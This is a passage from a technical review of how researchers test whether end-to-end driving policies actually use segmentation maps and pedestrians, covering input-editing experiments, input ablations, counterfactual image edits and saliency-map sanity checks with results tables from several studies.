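*Planning-Aligned Pretraining of BEV Representations with Sparse Action-Conditioned Targets* (Song and Hwang, 2026) concentrates on the parts of the scene the car might drive through. A laser scan divides the ground into occupied, free and unobserved cells, and simple rules generate possible movements of the car. An encoder learns to predict from camera images how much of the car's width would be occupied or unobserved along each movement. During pretraining, Song and Hwang hide the features at those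 locations and give a small prediction network the movement as input. They then transfer the encoder to an ordinary planner.

The table shows results for VAD-Tiny, a small camera-based planner, in open-loop tests on nuScenes. The map score is the mean average precision for lane dividers, crossings and road boundaries, which the system draws as lines.

| Pretraining | Map score | Distance from human path | Collision rate |
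|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.419 | 0.662 m | 0.51% |
| Full method | 0.439 | 0.603 m | 0.19% |
| Hidden features only | 0.443 | 0.655 m | 0.52% |
| Movement information only | 0.445 | 0.705 m | 0.55% |
| Full method, depth estimated from cameras | 0.439 | 0.563 m | 0.56% |
| Detection and map labels | 0.397 | 0.504 m | 0.19% |

The two partial versions produced slightly better maps than the full method but collided almost three times as often. Each also beat the full method on at least one measure of predicting other road users' movements. Replacing laser measurements with estimated depth left the map score unchanged but tripled the collision rate. The version with the worst map had almost the lowest collision rate, and its paths were closest to the human driver's.

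The collision counts are small. There were 5,119 usable test samples, so a rate of 0.19% corresponds to about 10 collisions and 0.55% to about 28. Song and Hwang also found that collision rates went up and down during training and correlated only weakly with the other scores. They recommend reporting collisions separately, which seems wise. With VAD-Base, a larger planner, their full method cut the gap between the planned path and the human driver's from 0.74 to 0.56 metres, but raised the collision rate from 0.31% to 0.40%.

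Lane dividers and road boundaries help a car stay on course, but even a perfect map of them doesn't show a van parked across the lane, so this map score might not predict collisions.

### What a correlation says about the policy

If the engineer tries five segmentation networks with very different mIoU scores and the car drives equally well with all of them, the policy may be ignoring the map. Or it may use the map but also get the same information from another source, such as the camera image, which makes the map redundant. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the side tasks raised TransFuser's score by a point when it had no vision network. They didn't raise it when TransFuser used DINOv3, apparently because DINOv3's features made the side tasks unnecessary.

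More accurate segmentation may also fail to raise the driving score because even the worst map is good enough or because the planner is the limit. *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026) gave two planners the true positions of objects in closed-loop tests. PDM-Closed succeeded in 89.7% of events and Diffusion Planner in 56.8%. Better detection can't do much about the errors Diffusion Planner makes when it already has the true positions.

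Finally, the improvement may be in classes or details that don't matter for the task. If a network gains 6 points on vegetation alone, mIoU over six classes rises by one point, but a sensible policy should not drive differently. The policies in *Label Efficient Visual Abstractions for Autonomous Driving* likewise did not need precise outlines in traffic. Scoring each class separately, and only on objects near the car's path, would help the engineer recognise this case.

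A strong correlation is also hard to interpret if researchers train a new policy for each map, as Zhang and colleagues and Song and Hwang did. The features and the action head then change along with the map, and any of the three could be responsible for the better driving.

The evidence is much better if the engineer keeps fixed a policy whose only input is the segmentation map and replaces only the segmentation network. Any consistent change in the driving must then come through the map. *Beyond the Benchmark* used this approach with detected objects instead of label maps. With improved detections, PDM-Closed succeeded more often for all three detectors tested, mainly because it had fewer collisions, and Diffusion Planner succeeded more often for two of them. The planners therefore used the detections in some way. An engineer who got the same result with label maps would still not know which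 class mattered, since a better network often labels both pedestrians and lane markings more accurately.

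## Testing what a policy uses by changing its input

To test whether a car brakes because of a pedestrian, an engineer can remove the pedestrian from the policy's input, leave everything else unchanged and run the policy again. The weights stay fixed, so the result applies to the policy the car actually uses, whereas retraining with fewer classes would produce a different policy.

### Edit and compare

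To test whether a policy uses an object, such as a pedestrian, an engineer records what the policy does with the original input. They then remove the pedestrian, run the policy again, and note how much the action changes and in which direction. Any edit disturbs the input slightly, which alone may shift the action, so they also test an irrelevant edit of about the same size, such as erasing a litter bin from the same stretch of pavement. Removing the pedestrian has to change the action clearly more than removing the bin does.

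Suppose three cars approach the crossing at the same speed and all brake at 3.0 metres per second squared. The table gives invented figures for how hard each brakes after an edit.

| Change to the scene | Car A | Car B | Car C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Litter bin erased | 2.9 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| Pedestrian erased | 0.3 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Stripes erased | 2.8 | 0.3 | 2.8 |
| Pedestrian and stripes erased | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

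Car A brakes for the pedestrian, car B brakes for the crosswalk stripes, and car C brakes if it detects either. Erasing only one of them therefore makes almost no difference to C. An engineer who erased only the pedestrian would think that B and C both ignore people. But C would stop for a pedestrian on a road without stripes and B would not, so pasting a pedestrian onto such a road would also tell the two cars apart.

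One scene is weak evidence, so the engineer should repeat the test at many crossings, using scenes where the pedestrian should affect the car's plan. If the person is walking away from the road, a good driver would plan the same way without them, so it isn't a mistake if the car's plan doesn't change.

### The same test with each connection

If the policy receives only the label map, the engineer can relabel the pedestrian's pixels as whatever lies behind them, perhaps pavement and building. If the car then no longer brakes, the policy depends on those pixels, since nothing else in its input has changed. With a soft map, which gives each pixel a probability for every class, the engineer has to replace all the probabilities at those pixels, because a remaining 10% probability of "pedestrian" may be enough to make the car brake.

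Erasing the person from the camera image instead of the segmentation map tests the segmentation network and the policy together. If the two tests give different results, the network must have produced a map from the edited image that differs from the one the engineer edited by hand, and comparing the two maps will show where.

If the policy receives both the map and the image, the engineer needs to erase the pedestrian from the map alone, from the image alone and from both. Suppose the car brakes at 3.0 with the pedestrian in both, 2.9 without the pedestrian in the map, 0.5 without the pedestrian in the image and 0.3 without the pedestrian in either (again, invented numbers). This car's braking depends on the image and almost not at all on the pedestrian mask on the engineer's screen. Zhao and colleagues in effect ran the map-only test when they gave a robot arm wrong masks. One difficulty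 is that erasing the pedestrian from only one input makes the map and the image contradict each other, which may hardly ever have happened in training.

If the map is only a side output, editing it can't change the action, so the engineer has to edit the image instead, for example by removing a pedestrian, and record both the decoded map and the action. The result is most informative when the pedestrian disappears from the map but the car brakes exactly as before, because the map then described the pedestrian correctly, but the pedestrian wasn't why the car braked. If the pedestrian's mask and the braking both disappear, the car does respond to the pedestrian, though perhaps through different features from those the map head reads. To find out whether the features are the same, the engineer has to change the features themselves.

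### Six driving systems and a missing pedestrian

Yang and colleagues ran the image version of this test on six released driving policies: three planners that work with a bird's-eye view (LTF, DiffusionDrive and DiffusionDriveV2) and three VLAs (SimLingo, AutoVLA and Alpamayo-1.5).

To remove a pedestrian, the researchers projected the person's recorded 3D position into the camera image and used Segment Anything to create a mask of the person. They widened the mask by nine pixels and filled it using an inpainting network, which generates a plausible background. For DiffusionDriveV2, which also uses LiDAR, they also deleted the laser points around the person. For the irrelevant edit, they made the original image look like night by reducing its light and colour and adding a blue tint and some noise.

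Faster R-CNN, a separate detector used to check the edits, found the pedestrian in every original image, in 8.5% of those with the pedestrian removed, and in 89.9% of the darkened ones. Removal therefore nearly always worked, and darkening usually left the person recognisable.

Each policy plans a path X, with a position for every tenth of a second over 2.5 seconds. The two main measurements are

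F = average distance between X(original) and X(pedestrian removed)

I = average distance between X(original) and X(darkened)

where the averages run over the points in time. Yang and colleagues call F the faithfulness displacement and I the interference displacement. They divide the mean of F by the mean of I to get a "causal faithfulness ratio", which should be far above 1 for a policy that responds to pedestrians and ignores lighting.

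The table shows results on street images from nuScenes. For the last two columns, the researchers set the policy's speed input to 8 metres per second and checked whether the planned path hit the pedestrian at their logged position. They checked the plans made with the pedestrian visible and those made after removing the pedestrian.

| Policy | Ratio of F to I | Planned distance, relative to human driver | Collisions, pedestrian visible | Collisions, pedestrian removed |
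|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 0.23 | 0.50 | 7.6% | 9.2% |
| LTF | 0.23 | 0.79 | 9.9% | 10.7% |
| DiffusionDriveV2 | 0.47 | 0.88 | 3.1% | 6.1% |
| SimLingo | 0.23 | 2.19 | 40.5% | 36.6% |
| AutoVLA | 0.44 | 1.01 | 32.1% | 29.8% |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 0.25 | 1.13 | 11.2% | 11.2% |

Darkening the image moved every policy's path at least twice as far as removing the pedestrian did. The collision columns are more worrying, because seeing the pedestrian made little difference to whether the plan hit them. DiffusionDrive has few collisions mostly because it plans to drive only half as far as a human would, so its collision rate alone could make it look good at avoiding people.

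Darkening changes every pixel of the image, while removing the pedestrian changes only a small patch, so a low ratio may mean that a policy is very sensitive to lighting rather than that it ignores pedestrians. Still, some of the policies responded to darkness in ways that are hard to defend. DiffusionDrive planned to drive 37% faster, SimLingo 16% and LTF 12%, and all three passed closer to the pedestrian.

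In a fairer control, the researchers pasted inpainted patches onto empty road. These patches had 5% to 17% of the effect of removing a pedestrian. So most of F comes from the pedestrian, but F is small, and the changes often don't make the plan safer.

Yang and colleagues then looked for cases where the policy avoided the pedestrian. They used 246 NAVSIM scenes from Singapore with a pedestrian near the car's path. The recorded car was standing still in most of these scenes, so the right plan often didn't depend on the pedestrian. To address this, they ran each scene at the recorded speed and again with the speed input set to 4 and 8 metres per second, which gave 246 × 6 × 3 = 4,428 pairs of plans. In 787 pairs, the policy needed to react because the plan made without the pedestrian came within a metre of where the person was about to be.

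A response counted as genuine avoidance if the visible pedestrian moved the plan by at least 0.5 metres on average and increased the clearance by at least 0.5 metres. The first condition is easy to meet, since braking at about 0.5 metres per second squared is enough. Only 15 of the 787 responses (1.9%) met both conditions. The median change in clearance was between 0.00 and 0.03 metres for every policy.

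However, the clearance condition may miss some good responses, because the paper defines clearance as an average over the whole 2.5 seconds, including any time after a collision. Suppose a pedestrian stands 8 metres ahead of a car travelling at 8 metres per second. If the car continues at that speed, it hits the pedestrian after one second and then moves away, so its average distance from them is 5.2 metres. If it stops 2 metres short, the average is only 3.2 metres, so the emergency stop would count as moving closer.

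The 1.9% could therefore be too low. But emergency stops would also have shortened the planned path by many metres, and the median change in planned distance was at most 0.08 metres for every policy. Given this and the collision rates, the clearance formula is very unlikely to have missed many emergency stops.

Another caveat is that the tests are open-loop, so a car that fails to react in one frame never gets the chance to react in the next. The researchers also set the speed input to 8 metres per second while the camera showed a stationary car's view. This is an odd combination, particularly for policies that receive several frames in a row. The VLAs use more than one camera, and the researchers edited only the front image, but they kept only scenes in which the pedestrian appeared in no other view.

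The table is also harder to interpret because some models were tested on unfamiliar kinds of data. The three bird's-eye-view planners had trained on NAVSIM data, so the nuScenes images were new to them. SimLingo had trained in CARLA, so all real images were new to it. On the NAVSIM scenes, only SimLingo faced unfamiliar data. It moved its plan towards the pedestrian 32 times and away 13 times, which may partly reflect the change from simulated to real images. Unfamiliarity can't explain the lack of avoidance by the other five models.

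The number of images the test needs depends on the question. Yang and colleagues estimate that 14 are enough to establish that darkening the image affects the policy more than the pedestrian does. They estimate that it takes between 57 and 1,326 to determine whether a policy responds to danger at all, because few images show a situation that requires a reaction.

It is less clear how many of the six policies learned to draw a label map. The released versions of LTF, DiffusionDrive and DiffusionDriveV2 probably had a segmentation head in training. Yang and colleagues trace all three back to TransFuser, and both TransFuser and DiffusionDrive drew a map as a side task in Zhang and colleagues' experiments. But Yang and colleagues don't confirm that the three had this head, and they don't mention one for the three VLAs.

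They also didn't decode any maps before and after removing the pedestrian. Such maps might not have shown the pedestrian anyway, because the maps from Zhang and colleagues' pretrained versions of TransFuser missed nearly every pedestrian pixel.

### Plans that follow the speedometer

A plan may also stay the same after the pedestrian disappears because the policy relies on the car's own motion. *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2023) finds that "ego status", which includes the car's current speed, is the main factor in planners' open-loop results on nuScenes, and that planners using nothing else can match the best systems. The paper states clearly that real cars shouldn't drive this way. One reason it gives for the result is that the dataset is imbalanced. About 75% of nuScenes scenes consist of driving straight on, so continuing at the current speed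 is usually close to what the human driver did.

Ordinary scores can't replace editing the input, because a policy could detect no pedestrians and still keep its place in the ranking. On nuScenes, removing the pedestrian changed the average distance between the six policies' plans and the human path by at most 0.07 metres.

It also affects which frames the engineer should use. Once the recorded car has begun to slow, erasing the person may make little difference, just as erasing the stripes makes little difference to car C. A frame from a second earlier, when the car was still at full speed, gives a better test.

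Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *CausalVAD*, gave planners false speed readings. The average path error of VAD-tiny, the small camera-based planner from Song and Hwang's experiments, rose from 0.74 to 3.80 metres when they halved the speed reading, and to 6.94 metres when they set it to zero. They interpret this as reliance on a shortcut. Some of the increase is to be expected, however, because a car that really is going half as fast should plan a shorter path. According to the paper's supplement, its VAD-tiny also has no ego-status input, such as speed, which is hard to reconcile with these figures.

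### Switching off a planner's inputs

Many planners receive structured information, such as obstacle positions, in addition to features computed from sensor data. Researchers can set one of these inputs to zero and see whether the car still drives well. This is easier than editing images, but the results are hard to interpret.

In *Exploring the Causality of End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Li, Li and colleagues (2024) changed the inputs to DriveInsight, a planner they built for the CARLA simulator. DriveInsight turns camera images and LiDAR points into bird's-eye-view features, and it also receives a street map, obstacles, traffic lights, stop signs, the car's speed and the route. In their experiments, all the structured information came from the simulator, so it contained no perception errors. The driving score is the share of the route completed, reduced for collisions and traffic offences.

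| Input set to zero | Driving score |
|---|---|
| None | 95.3 |
| Bird's-eye-view features | 51.7 |
| Street map | 94.6 |
| Obstacles | 94.9 |
| Stop signs | 94.9 |
| Traffic lights | 49.7 |
| Current speed | 88.6 |
| Target point | 32.6 |
| Detailed route | 20.6 |

Removing the map or the obstacles made almost no difference. Removing the navigation command (such as "left" or "right") raised the score by 1.3 points, so differences of that size are probably noise. Li and colleagues conclude that the map, the command, stop signs and obstacles are insignificant for the final plan.

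That conclusion goes too far, because the bird's-eye-view features also contain information about roads and obstacles. The planner may therefore resemble car C, which needs only one of its two cues. Li and colleagues suggest this themselves when they find that noise in the map hardly affects the driving. Checking it would require removing the obstacles from both inputs. When they hid random parts of the features but left the structured information in place, the car collided more often and ran more red lights. So the structured inputs can't fully make up for missing features, although the features seem able to make up for a missing map.

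Training also made the planner more tolerant of missing inputs, because Li and colleagues used dropout, randomly masking certain inputs so that the planner wouldn't depend too much on any one. A planner that has sometimes trained without its map can drive well without it in the test, even if it uses the map whenever it is available. The test town was also in the training data, and as in the video game experiments, the map might matter more in a new place.

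Large drops can also be misleading. Setting the detailed route to zero cut the score to 20.6, which suggests that the planner follows the route closely. But when Li and colleagues replaced the route with a different one and left the target point unchanged, the car's behaviour hardly changed. It followed false directions only when they changed both, and then it would even drive towards the edge of the road. A route of zeros is still an input to the planner. If positions are relative to the car, it places every point at the car's current position, which would not happen on a real journey.

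The evidence is much clearer for traffic lights. Removing them cut the score to 49.7, and changing a light from green to red made the car brake before the stop line. The color change gives better evidence because a red light is a normal input and the car reacted correctly. Engineers should also use normal inputs when they edit label maps, where they can, by replacing a pedestrian with pavement instead of filling the mask with zeros.

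In *MAP*, Yin, Kan and Watzenig (2025) studied UniV2X, a driving system that combines data from a car's sensors and roadside sensors and has separate parts for tracking road users, segmenting the map and predicting motion. They masked the output of one part at a time and measured the planned paths on real recordings.

| Output masked | Distance from human path | Collision rate | Off-road rate |
|---|---|---|---|
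| None | 3.46 m | 0.34% | 0.74% |
| Tracking | 3.43 m | 0.74% | 0.89% |
| Segmentation | 3.46 m | 0.44% | 0.74% |
| Motion prediction | 3.43 m | 0.74% | 0.94% |

Without the segmentation, the paths were just as close to the human driver's, and the off-road rate stayed the same. Yin and colleagues suspect that the planner fails to make good use of these outputs. They may again be redundant, because the planner also works from bird's-eye-view features. For tracking and motion prediction, the distance from the human path alone would be misleading, since collisions doubled when either was missing. There were few collisions, though. The rates are all consistent with about 675 test samples, and if that is the number, masking the tracking raised the collisions 4.5 seconds ahead from about four to seven.

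Yin and colleagues then built a planner, also called MAP, in which segmentation has a direct route to the plan. One part combines the segmentation features with the car's motion to produce a query, Q(map), and another produces Q(plan) from the bird's-eye-view features and the car's motion. The system mixes them as

Q = α · Q(plan) + (1 − α) · Q(map)

and decodes the path from the result. The weight α is between 0 and 1 and depends on the car's motion. In a smaller experiment with a fifth of the data, removing the map part increased the distance from the human path from 2.88 to 3.22 metres and the off-road rate from 0.45% to 1.13%. Collisions went the other way, from 2.48% to 1.35%. Yin and colleagues blame the full system's collisions on the tracking and prediction parts they had left out to save memory.

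The segmentation had no measurable effect on the path in one system and a clear effect in the other, which fits the idea that the connection between segmentation and planner matters. But MAP's planner receives the features used to produce the segmentation, not the finished segmentation map, and someone reading that map would still have to guess which part of it the planner used.

Tang and colleagues got a large effect by adding noise instead of removing anything. VAD-tiny represents lane dividers, crossings and road boundaries as lists of numbers called map queries, and uses other queries for road users. The researchers added random noise to one group of queries at a time, at the point where the planner combines them with information about the car itself.

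| Strength of noise | Path error, noise on map | Collision rate, noise on map | Path error, noise on road users | Collision rate, noise on road users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.74 m | 0.44% | 0.74 m | 0.44% |
| 0.5 | 0.79 m | 0.44% | 0.79 m | 0.65% |
| 0.7 | 1.08 m | 0.49% | 0.84 m | 1.77% |
| 0.9 | 2.35 m | 2.37% | 0.98 m | 1.87% |

The map queries can affect VAD-tiny's path. Noise on the map mainly shifted the path, while moderate noise on road users mainly caused collisions. This is roughly what one would expect if the planner uses the map to choose its path and the road users to avoid collisions.

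Tang and colleagues instead think the damage comes from spurious links, such as a habit of slowing at every intersection, and that their training method, CausalVAD, removes them. With the strongest map noise, CausalVAD's path error rose only from 0.54 to 0.86 metres. The test doesn't show whether CausalVAD uses the map more sensibly or has learned to use it less, which would also make it less sensitive to noise.

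Noise at a strength of 0.9 may also make the map queries unlike those of any real street, and a network can produce almost anything when its input is so different from its training data. This could partly explain the jump from 1.08 to 2.35 metres. Replacing the map queries with those from another real street would avoid much of the problem. If that street bends to the left and the planned path bends with it, the planner is following the map. The noise experiment shows only that the path gets worse, not whether it follows the altered map.

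DriveInsight and VAD-tiny therefore don't necessarily use their maps in very different ways. DriveInsight's planner lost its map input but still had good features, and training may have prepared it for that. VAD-tiny's planner received badly wrong map queries, which training on ordinary streets would not have prepared it for. To compare the two planners, researchers would have to make the same realistic edit in both.

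### Images edited to reverse a decision

In all these tests, the researcher chooses the edit and observes the result. For a counterfactual explanation, the researcher chooses the result, such as "go" instead of "stop", and a program searches for a small change to the image that produces it. If M is the driving model and x the original image, the program looks for an image x′ as similar as possible to x for which M(x′) is "go".

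Label maps are useful here for editing the image. *SAFE* (Samadi, Shirian and colleagues, 2023) describes a method called STEEX, which uses segmentation to divide the image into regions. A user selects a class, such as traffic lights, and the program looks for a new appearance for that region that reverses the driving model's decision. OCTET, a later method, treats objects individually, so it can also move a single car or change its appearance. Neither method requires the driving model to have its own label map, so both can be used with any of the three connections.

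If changing only the traffic light turns "stop" into "go", the decision in that scene depended on something about the light. The presence of a pedestrian might also have been enough to reverse it. Failing to find an edit that changes the decision proves less, since the search program may have missed one.

Samadi and colleagues object that a region chosen by the user may not contain the smallest change that reverses the decision. Their own program uses a saliency map, which marks the pixels that most affect the model's output, and penalises changes elsewhere during training:

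loss = Σ |x − x′| · (1 − s)

where s is the saliency of each pixel, from 0 to 1. Their aim is reasonable if nobody knows what the model relies on. But the engineer at the crossing has already asked about the pedestrian, and a method that lets them select the pedestrian's region answers that question more directly.

A bigger worry is that an edited image may change the model's output for a different reason than it appears to. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, point out that counterfactual explanations are formally equivalent to adversarial examples, images with small changes that make a network give the wrong answer. Both are slightly altered inputs that lead to a different output. They argue that the difference lies in what the change means to people. People can understand an explanation that turns a red light green. If a faint pattern in the same pixels has the same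 effect on the model, the engineer learns that the model is fragile, but not that it responds to the colour of the light.

Checking with a separate detector, as Yang and colleagues did, helps here because a pattern that fools one network may not fool another. The engineer should also have the program redraw the image without any intended change and run the model on the result. If the redrawn image also reverses the decision, the edit to the traffic light didn't cause the reversal.

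### Saliency maps and their sanity checks

Researchers often show saliency maps on their own, as a quick picture of what a network responds to. Many methods compute these maps from gradients, which measure how much the output would change if a pixel changed slightly. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) gives the example of the function f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, whose gradient is the pair of weights (w₁, w₂). Similarly, the toy car that brakes with a force of u·p + v·s has the gradient (u, v). For the car that brakes only for stripes, the gradient is (0, 1), so a saliency map would correctly highlight the stripes and leave the pedestrian dark.

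Saliency maps can fail for car C, which brakes at full strength if either the pedestrian or the stripes are present. Making one of them slightly fainter changes nothing, so the map could be dark in both places even though they are why the car is braking. Gradients describe the effect of small changes, not of removing a whole person from the scene.

Li and colleagues made saliency maps for DriveInsight with a method based on Grad-CAM, which works on a layer of features instead of pixels. For each feature channel A(k), they average the gradient of a planned waypoint over all Z positions in the layer:

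α(k) = (1/Z) Σ ∂p / ∂A(k, i, j)

They then sum the channels, each weighted by its α(k), separately for the waypoint's two coordinates, and combine the results. The maps highlighted obstacles ahead of the car, traffic lights and drivable lanes. In a separate gradient analysis, the planner was more sensitive to the obstacle input when something was in its way, even though setting that input to zero had hardly affected the driving score. These two results are compatible because a planner can respond to an input in particular scenes and still drive adequately without it on most journeys.

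Maps like these can look convincing, because they highlight the objects a driver would look at, without showing what the network learned. Even an edge detector, which traces outlines in the image and uses nothing from the network, can produce a sensible-looking picture. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* proposes replacing the network's trained weights with random ones, either all at once, layer by layer or in a single layer, and computing the saliency map again. Randomizing the weights removes what the network learned, so a map that stays the same can't have been showing it.

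A related test trains a second network on shuffled labels, which have no real connection to the images, and compares that network's maps with the original ones. According to *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), two popular methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, produce maps that don't depend on the model's weights or its training data. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applies both tests to object detectors, which are closer to a car's perception system than image classifiers are.

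The tests have been less decisive than they first appeared. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) finds that the outcome of the random-weights test depends on the images used. The researchers built images containing several objects, only one of which determined the right answer, so they knew which object a good map should highlight. Both ordinary gradients and Guided Backpropagation passed on these tasks. The researchers also acknowledge that nobody knows the correct saliency map for real images.

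If a saliency map changes when the model's weights are randomized, the map depends on the weights, but it could still point to the wrong objects. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports that its image classifier's saliency maps change a great deal under this test, and takes this as a sign that the highlighted regions are "indeed what the model sees", which the test can't establish.

The engineer can apply the same test to the label map. If they randomise the policy's weights and leave the segmentation network unchanged, the car will drive very badly, but the map for any given camera image will be the same as before. (If the map is a side output of the policy, they must randomise only the action head, because the map head needs the encoder.) So even an accurate label map contains no information by itself about what the policy has learned.

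A saliency map can still save the engineer work. Erasing every object in a busy street one at a time takes many runs of the policy, while a gradient map takes roughly one forward and one backward pass. If the map highlights the white stripes as the car approaches the crossing, the engineer has good reason to erase them first.
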